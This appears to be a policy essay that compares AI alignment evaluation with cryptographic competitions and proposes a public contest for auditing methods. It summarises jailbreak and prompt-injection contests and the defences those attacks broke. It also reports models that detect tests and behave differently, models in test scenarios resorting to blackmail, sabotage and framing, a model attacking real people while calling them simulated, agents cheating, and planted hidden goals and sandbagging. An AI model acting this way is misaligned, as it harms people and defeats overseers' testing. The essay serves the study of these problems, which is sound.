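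Researchers then turned to language models and two new problems. One was jailbreaks, and the other was prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email or web page for a model to read and obey. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against these. Most had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team used four methods: three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Its automated attacks had these success rates:

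| Kind of defence | Number | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for three |
| A hidden check | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One of the trained defences had let through only 2 per cent of a fixed list of older attacks, compared with 96 per cent of the new ones. One of the hidden checks relied partly on attackers not knowing about it. As Kerckhoffs would have expected, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew about the check, 95 per cent of the time compared with 76 per cent.

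Altogether, the attacks in the three papers defeated 32 of 34 defences. The true failure rate may be lower, because researchers who want to make a point about weak testing may choose defences they expect to break. The 2018 figure of seven out of nine is less open to this objection, because it covers one conference's accepted defences. By comparison, attackers broke five of the 15 AES candidates in their first year.

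### Contests open to anyone

Public contests show that many people are willing to attack AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held by the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The contest set 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a rule the model was supposed to keep, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. AI judges made the first ruling, and government experts heard appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly got every model to misbehave in every way tested.

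*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller sequel. An attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

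The largest AES conference drew 230 people, so turnout is no obstacle. But the contestants who attacked AI models had less freedom than cryptanalysts, who can study the complete cipher on their own computers. The contestants saw only a model's behaviour and did not know which model it was. Attackers can download open models and study them as fully, but companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

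Publishing the attacks is also harder. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks on an open model. They shared the rest only with the companies concerned and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. This was sensible because the models were already in use, but most researchers cannot learn from the full set of attacks. Cipher candidates are not yet protecting anyone's data during a competition, so people can publish attacks on them immediately.

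Successful attacks often carried over from one model to another. In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and a selection of the best also worked on two models that had not taken part. However, none of the 95 published attacks worked on any of the closed models in the later contest. A successful attack on today's model is still a useful warning about the next one. A competition is supposed to supply evidence in the form of failed attacks, but these are a less useful guide to the next model, which may have weaknesses of its own.

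### Why the breaks did not build trust

Cipher competitions also produce many breaks, but some ciphers survive. People trust AES-128 because attacks on all ten rounds have failed, and they can compare those failures with successful attacks on versions with fewer rounds. Attacks on machine-learning defences have usually defeated the complete defence, so there are few surviving defences to trust.

Cryptographers also turned attacks into design rules. Once differential cryptanalysis was public, a designer could estimate how likely the attack's best pattern of differences was to hold, and add rounds until the attack took more work than trying every key. Machine learning has one partial equivalent, in which developers search for the most damaging inputs during training and teach the model to resist them. According to Nasr and colleagues, this gives meaningful protection, but only against the types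 of attack included in the search. They also found that testing had got worse. Designers of language-model defences often reuse fixed lists of old attacks, and those who run automated attacks seldom adapt them to the defence.

Designing a filter is harder than designing a cipher in one respect, because a filter has to separate harmful text from harmless text that may look nearly the same. Making the filter stricter also blocks more legitimate requests, whereas a cipher treats every message alike, and its designer can widen the security margin by accepting slower encryption. Many of the successful attacks in the 2025 study contained nothing obviously harmful, and the filters could not have caught them without many more false alarms.

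A supporter of competitions could reply that machine learning never had an institution to vet defences this way. Designers tested and published their own defences, and no organiser required them to withstand years of attack by rivals before anyone relied on them. This is a fair reply, and a long competition might have produced something better. But the record suggests that the early rounds would eliminate nearly everything.

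The record is also only indirect evidence about alignment. These defences protect a model from outsiders who want to misuse or hijack it, while many alignment techniques are meant to affect what the model does when nobody is attacking. We therefore can't tell whether a model has good goals just from whether it can be tricked.

### Looking for a unit of margin

AES with a 128-bit key has a security margin of three rounds, because it uses ten rounds and the known attacks that are substantially faster than brute force reach only seven. Researchers have not agreed on what to count to measure a similar margin for alignment techniques.

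Adding parameters does not reliably make a model harder to attack, so model size, though the obvious substitute for the number of rounds, is not a dependable one. In the 2025 contest, robustness had little connection with either size or ability. GPT-4.5, for instance, was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

Another problem with the comparison is that cryptographers attack weakened versions of a cipher, while users rely on the full version, which is harder to break. Alignment researchers can attack only existing models, and they worry that a technique will fail on more capable ones. The technique's safety margin would be the gap between today's models and the first model on which it fails, and nobody can measure that gap without building that model.

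Another candidate is the effort an attacker needs. The UK government, announcing the AI Security Institute's first trends report, said the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass every system they tried. By comparison, adding six bits to a cipher's key makes a search through all possible keys take 64 times as long.

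The hours needed to jailbreak a model also depend on the testers' skill, and could fall to almost nothing once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works. Attacks on ciphers are instead measured by the number of steps in a published algorithm, which is the same for everyone. Nasr and colleagues argued that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day.

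Failure rates are easier to compare, at least within one contest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 34 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success when 8.5 per cent of attempts succeed, and about 600 when 0.5 per cent do. But contestants differed in skill and chose their own targets, so different contestants would have produced different rates. The rates also depend on how successes are counted. In the 2025 contest, about 3.4 per cent of individual attempts succeeded, but the organisers counted successes per user session, which gave an average of 12.7 per cent.

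Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks kept rising in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest ended. Bernstein proposed running cipher competitions until new attacks stop appearing, and by that rule this contest ended far too early. The finding is weaker than it sounds, however, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and many of the later successes may have been variations on earlier ones.

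The most promising measure is the share of scenarios an attacker can break within a fixed number of tries, which combines effort with failure rate. After the 2025 contest, the organisers tested 19 models this way using 4,700 of the best attacks. With one try per scenario, the attacks broke 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they broke nearly all of them for most models. Organisers could repeat the test on each new model, but they would need fresh attacks every time, just as an evaluation needs fresh questions.

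### What carries over from training

The fourth premise also applies to the techniques themselves. A training method may remove a fault from the test without removing it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional scenarios in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They retrained it on several sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

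| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the reasons explained | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set of examples, the person had the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples looked quite unlike the test. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

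A competition that used only the published test would have scored the last two methods as equal, although one generalised much better, which is another reason for organisers to keep some tests secret. Cipher designers can also prepare too narrowly for known attacks. IBM, for example, made DES stronger against differential than against linear cryptanalysis. But the linear attack on DES was still far from practical, while a model that has only learned to pass a test may misbehave as soon as the situation changes.

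In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is the most direct support for the fourth premise, but 4.7 is a modest factor. The main deception experiment used a model with about two billion parameters, and one 4.7 times larger would have about nine billion. The sandbagging model Cedar had 70 billion.

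Those experiments also did not show whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks, which new models undergo. Kutasov and colleagues did find that some of their improvements lasted through later training. In December, Lindsey (2026) summarised the company's experience less hopefully in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Improvements can therefore carry over broadly, but nobody can yet assume that those from a new technique will.

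### A model can recognise a test

A cipher gives the same output for the same key and message no matter who uses it, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

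That figure alone does not show that the test was useless, because the model might suspect a test just as often in ordinary use. Testers therefore need to compare the two rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this by counting how often the model, Beam, said it was in a test. Beam said so about as often in most of the developers' safety tests as in ordinary use, but the jailbreak test was an exception.

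Counting statements misses suspicions that do not appear in a model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found cases where a belief that it was being tested did not appear in its output. Testers can also ask models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

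Models have already spoiled some results by recognising that they were being tested. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become much better at noticing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. The same paper cites evidence that larger open models recognise tests better. If that continues, good test results will mean less as models improve, which would make them a poor basis for a standard.

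*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that in reruns of the UK institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators advised evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says its targets are simulated.

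### Testing again on every new model

Supporters of a competition can accept all of this and still point out that a technique can be used on later models as well. Developers can apply it to each new system and repeat the tests instead of assuming that old results still hold, much as NIST's programme tests each new implementation of AES. The competition would then select both the technique and the tests.

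Repeating the tests could be quick. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The AI agents doing such work also need supervision, since a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the study of the ten faults.

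But a record built this way grows slowly, because each generation of models provides only one trial of whether the technique carries over. Five successes in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the technique fails on fewer than 45 per cent of generations. After 20 successes the limit would still be 14 per cent. Even these figures assume that the next generation resembles the earlier ones, and Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 shows how a new way of using models can break that assumption.

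The tests must also still work on the new model. Organisers could check this by measuring how much better than chance the model can tell tests from real use, though the model might conceal this ability. If it did much better than chance, they would have to make the tests more realistic before counting a good result in the technique's favour.

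## Who could run such a competition for alignment, and how long it would take

Retesting alignment techniques on every new model would require skilled attackers who gain by publishing breaks, an organiser whose choice developers will adopt, and enough time. These are the last three of the seven premises.

### Who gains by publishing a break

At the start of the SHA-3 competition, Bruce Schneier called it an "encryption demolition derby" and looked forward to it. "We will be trying to destroy each other's algorithms," he said in The Register's *US kicks off secure hash competition* (2008). A cryptographer who breaks a rival's design gets a paper and improves his own entry's chances. He also risks little, because few cryptographers work for a company that depends on the design.

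Researchers can build careers on attacking AI systems too, as the papers on broken machine-learning defences show. But many alignment researchers work for the companies whose methods a competition would test. If one of them breaks a method her employer uses, the employer decides whether she may publish, and publication could embarrass the company in front of customers. Companies sometimes publish such results, as Anthropic did with its blackmail tests, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar findings were never published.

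Entrants have an incentive to break each other's methods, and this rivalry worked well for AES. But an alignment technique, unlike an AES candidate, may already be part of a commercial product, which gives the company that sells it good reason not to enter. Universities and non-profit groups would therefore probably supply most of the early entries.

Plenty of researchers work outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that offers grants of up to £1 million. For the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and announced 60 grants. The applicants proposed their own research, and some may have no interest in attacking other people's. About a fifth of the money, £5.6 million, comes from OpenAI, which might make grantees hesitate to attack OpenAI's methods.

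Attackers would also need more money than cryptanalysts do, because retraining large models is expensive. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, reviewed 814 contests run by US agencies and warned that contests may attract fewer and weaker entrants if prizes do not reflect the work involved. One of their examples, the Cyber Grand Challenge, resembles a contest for auditing methods. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planted software bugs in a closed network, and competing programs had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA received over 100 applications in 2013 and paid seven finalists $750,000 each to build their programs. Referees scored the final in 2016, and the prizes came to about $9 million.

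### What outsiders can reach

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its internal state, retrain it, remove its safeguards and repeat an experiment exactly, without asking permission. Such models are also fairly up to date. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But to test a training method, an outsider also needs the developer's data and code.

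A company can instead give chosen outsiders access to its closed models or internal records. They can then study the systems that people use, but nobody else can repeat the work, and the company may limit what the outsiders publish. In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the company's recent acceleration. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the public report omitted the specific evidence for that conclusion.

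When a company does all the testing itself, outsiders can criticise its report and try prompts on the released model. But they cannot check whether the testers missed a hidden goal, because they lack the model's weights and the test results the company left out.

A competition could therefore hold its main rounds on open models, then ask companies to run the surviving methods on their closed models and publish the error rates. Readers would have to trust the companies only for the second step.

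### NIST and its AI centre

NIST has the most experience of running such contests. Its AI centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

The centre mostly writes voluntary guidance and measures what models can do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which it issued in October, sets out ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of their assigned tasks during training or testing. CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. In November the centre opened a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), to public comment until 22 February. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond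 what they could already do.

The centre has also worked with Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale withheld the data so that models could not learn the test. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described a separate NIST programme that will grade models on exclusive data. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026). NIST has come closest to an auditing contest as a partner in a competition to detect hidden attacks on training data, described in its *Spotlight*.

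NIST has many of the skills it would need, but the centre is poorly placed to lead. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on model safety, and the administration has asked its officials to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

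Closer ties to the White House would make the centre's verdicts harder for outsiders to accept, even if they brought the money and influence that some people expect. NIST won acceptance for AES by publishing its rules and reasons, whereas the White House finished a framework for testing leading models in August and had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The October guidance discloses the NSA's part on its title page, as NIST promised after Dual EC, but foreign companies would still have the old reasons for suspicion if the NSA helped to run a competition.

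### The UK institute and a researchers' consortium

AISI has more money and more relevant practice. Two of its internal teams competed in the auditing game with Cedar and Oak, which AISI used to study ten detection methods. It also published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, even though the incident had happened during its own tests and the model had tried to attack real people. This is encouraging because an organiser will sometimes have to publish results that embarrass it or its partners.

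But AISI funds and conducts research and does not choose standards. It is part of a British government department, cannot compel American companies to do anything, and relies on their cooperation for access to closed models.

Researchers could also organise a contest themselves, as they did with eSTREAM and CAESAR. They could start quickly and would not answer to any government. But a more influential body would have to back the result before many people used it, as happened with Ascon and ChaCha. Many of the best judges would also work for organisations with a stake in the result, so a committee that gave no reasons, as CAESAR's did, would be a bad model.

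The most practical arrangement may be to divide the work. Independent researchers would write the rules and judge the entries, AISI would pay for computing, and a standards body would decide later whether to adopt anything. Governments could then buy only models that have passed an audit by an approved method, which would give companies a reason to use the method without a law that applies to everyone.

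### The nearest proposals

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for an alignment competition like NIST's, with open entries, years of public attempts to break them, and a standard at the end. Several proposals contain parts of such a plan.

The proposal closest in structure to such a competition is the U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced in December 2025. It would have the Department of Homeland Security hold prize competitions on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a model's decisions, and on resistance to attack. The competition on resistance to attack could have separate phases for submitting models and for attacking them, with different contestants in each. The bill authorises $10 million for 2026 to 2030, little more than DARPA spent on prizes for one contest.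 It gives NIST only an advisory role and does not require a standard. A model that resists attack could still have bad goals of its own. AIP's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

A second bill, the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Booker, 2026), would offer prizes of at least $1 million through the National Science Foundation. Explainable AI is one of many possible topics. The foundation would have to publish a measure of success and a way to validate results for each challenge. Alignment would need both, but it would have to compete with health, energy and other fields to be chosen as a topic.

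IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* is closest in subject. It proposes a $250 million pilot to look for models in which a phrase or accidental condition triggers harmful behaviour. One group would test how well leading laboratories guard against this, and another would assess the tools for preventing it. The pilot is closer to a commissioned testing programme than to an open contest, but its budget is more realistic than the Senate bill's.

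### Other ways to vet a technique

A competition has to do something better than alternatives such as the safety case. In a safety case, a developer makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This addresses the deployed system directly, which a contest on open models does not. But the developer selects the evidence, and if much of it is secret, readers have to take the developer's word, as critics of DES had to take IBM's word that the cipher's S-boxes were sound.

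Private auditors can see evidence that a company would never publish. The METR study shows both this benefit and its drawback, since outsiders received the conclusion without all the evidence supporting it. Bug bounties, which pay people for each fault they report, attract many attackers and work on live products. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of security unless the company also reports how many people tried and for how long.

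Laboratories can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 with released models, publishing their findings. Like rival AES teams, they had the knowledge and the competitive motive to find flaws. But two companies that expect to repeat the exercise may go easy on each other, and no outsider decides what they test.

Only a competition would compare many methods on the same models under public rules. Its results would give the writer of a safety case a measured error rate for her auditing method and show a private auditor which method to use. It could not replace safety cases or private audits, because deployed systems differ from the contest models and run under different conditions.

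### Five to eight years

The cryptographic competitions took this long:

| Competition | Announcement to deadline | Deadline to selection | Selection to standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, from January 1997 | 17 months | 28 months | 13 months | 4 years 10 months |
| SHA-3, from November 2007 | 11 months | 48 months | 34 months | 7 years 9 months |
| CAESAR, from January 2013 | 14 months | 59 months | no standard | 6 years 1 month |
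| Post-quantum, from December 2016 | 11 months | 56 months | 25 months | 7 years 8 months |

The post-quantum figures only cover the period up to the first three standards, and the work continued afterward. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the project, from April 2018 to September 2025.

An alignment competition announced in January 2027 would finish in November 2031 on the AES timetable, or in October 2034 on the SHA-3 timetable. AI may have changed a great deal by then. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts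 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts are unstable. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also reported that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

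Recent experience is a reason for caution about the longer forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were further off. Eighteen months is a short test, and progress over the next 18 could be slower than predicted. But even Patel's date comes before the end of the AES timetable, so there is enough time only if progress is much slower than all these forecasters expect.

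Mowshowitz argued that a good plan must work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. A competition can do this if its early rounds are useful in themselves. Attackers broke about a third of the AES and post-quantum entries in roughly the first year. A year of attacks could also eliminate weak auditing methods, even if nobody could yet vouch for the ones that survived.

### How much time AI attackers could save

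AI systems could speed up only the middle stage in the table. If that stage had taken no time, AES would still have taken 30 months, the post-quantum project 36 months and SHA-3 45 months. People spent those months designing entries, commenting on drafts and writing standards. Organisers could shorten some of this, but the dispute over SHA-3's capacity shows how quickly people lose trust when they think they have missed an important decision.

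The middle stage would also take time, even with AI attackers, because someone has to check what they find. For seven-round AES, checking the result took longer than finding it. A contest for auditing methods avoids most of this checking, because the referee already knows which models have a planted goal and can score the answers immediately.

Human auditors would then be the slowest part of the contest. Those who examined Cedar, Oak and the other three models spent an average of 48 hours on each. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about five years (9,600 hours) to examine 200 models. Automatic methods can examine all 200 in parallel. A short contest would therefore have to exclude methods that rely on human judgement, even though a human auditor did very well against Anthropic's saboteurs.

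AI systems could also look for ways to defeat the auditing methods, but they sometimes give up early or cheat, so people would have to look too. If the AI system came from a company with an entry in the contest, the organisers should repeat its work with another company's model.

### An illustration: an 18-month contest for auditing methods

The following pilot is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. It uses the security game in which an auditor must say whether a model contains a planted goal.

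| Months | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Rules | Organisers publish draft rules, including what attackers may do, and answer comments |
| 4–6 | Entries | Teams submit automatic auditing programs with code, design rationale and a claimed advantage |
| 7–9 | Round one | Each program examines 200 models that the organisers made, half of them clean |
| 10–15 | Round two | Attackers study the programs and submit 20 recipes for planting goals; organisers make 100 new models with each |
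| 16–18 | Round three | The surviving programs face the most successful recipes on a newly released open model |

The earlier auditing game suggests some of the rules. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice game, could not give quantitative guarantees. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model, which limited their variety. The pilot would therefore use several model families and several teams of attackers. Referees would accept a planted model only if it had kept its general abilities and they could demonstrate its hidden behaviour.

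Organisers would publish both error rates alongside each program's advantage. A program that raised no false alarms on the 100 clean models in round one could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so organisers would have to state this limit with the results.

The score at which a program must withdraw depends on the advantage claimed for it. For example, a program with a claimed advantage of 0.5 should be right about 75 times in 100, and would leave the contest if it was right on 60 or fewer of the 100 models made with any one recipe. A program that met its claim would score that low in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, and would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of being wrongly removed over all 20 recipes. If a recipe cut a program's accuracy to 55 per cent, the program would be removed about 87 per cent of the time. The team could repair the program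 and enter it again, but with a new record.

Attackers would win a prize for each program they eliminated from the competition, and a smaller payment for a full account of a serious attempt that failed. Cryptanalysts seldom publish such accounts. If each test model cost $1,000 to make and check, the 2,200 models in the first two rounds would cost $2.2 million, before prizes and staff.

A program that survived all three rounds would go on a public list for one year. To stay listed, it would have to face new recipes on newer models. NIST has already moved towards this approach to AI security. It presented a mathematical proof from *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, by its researcher Vassilev (2026), as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.
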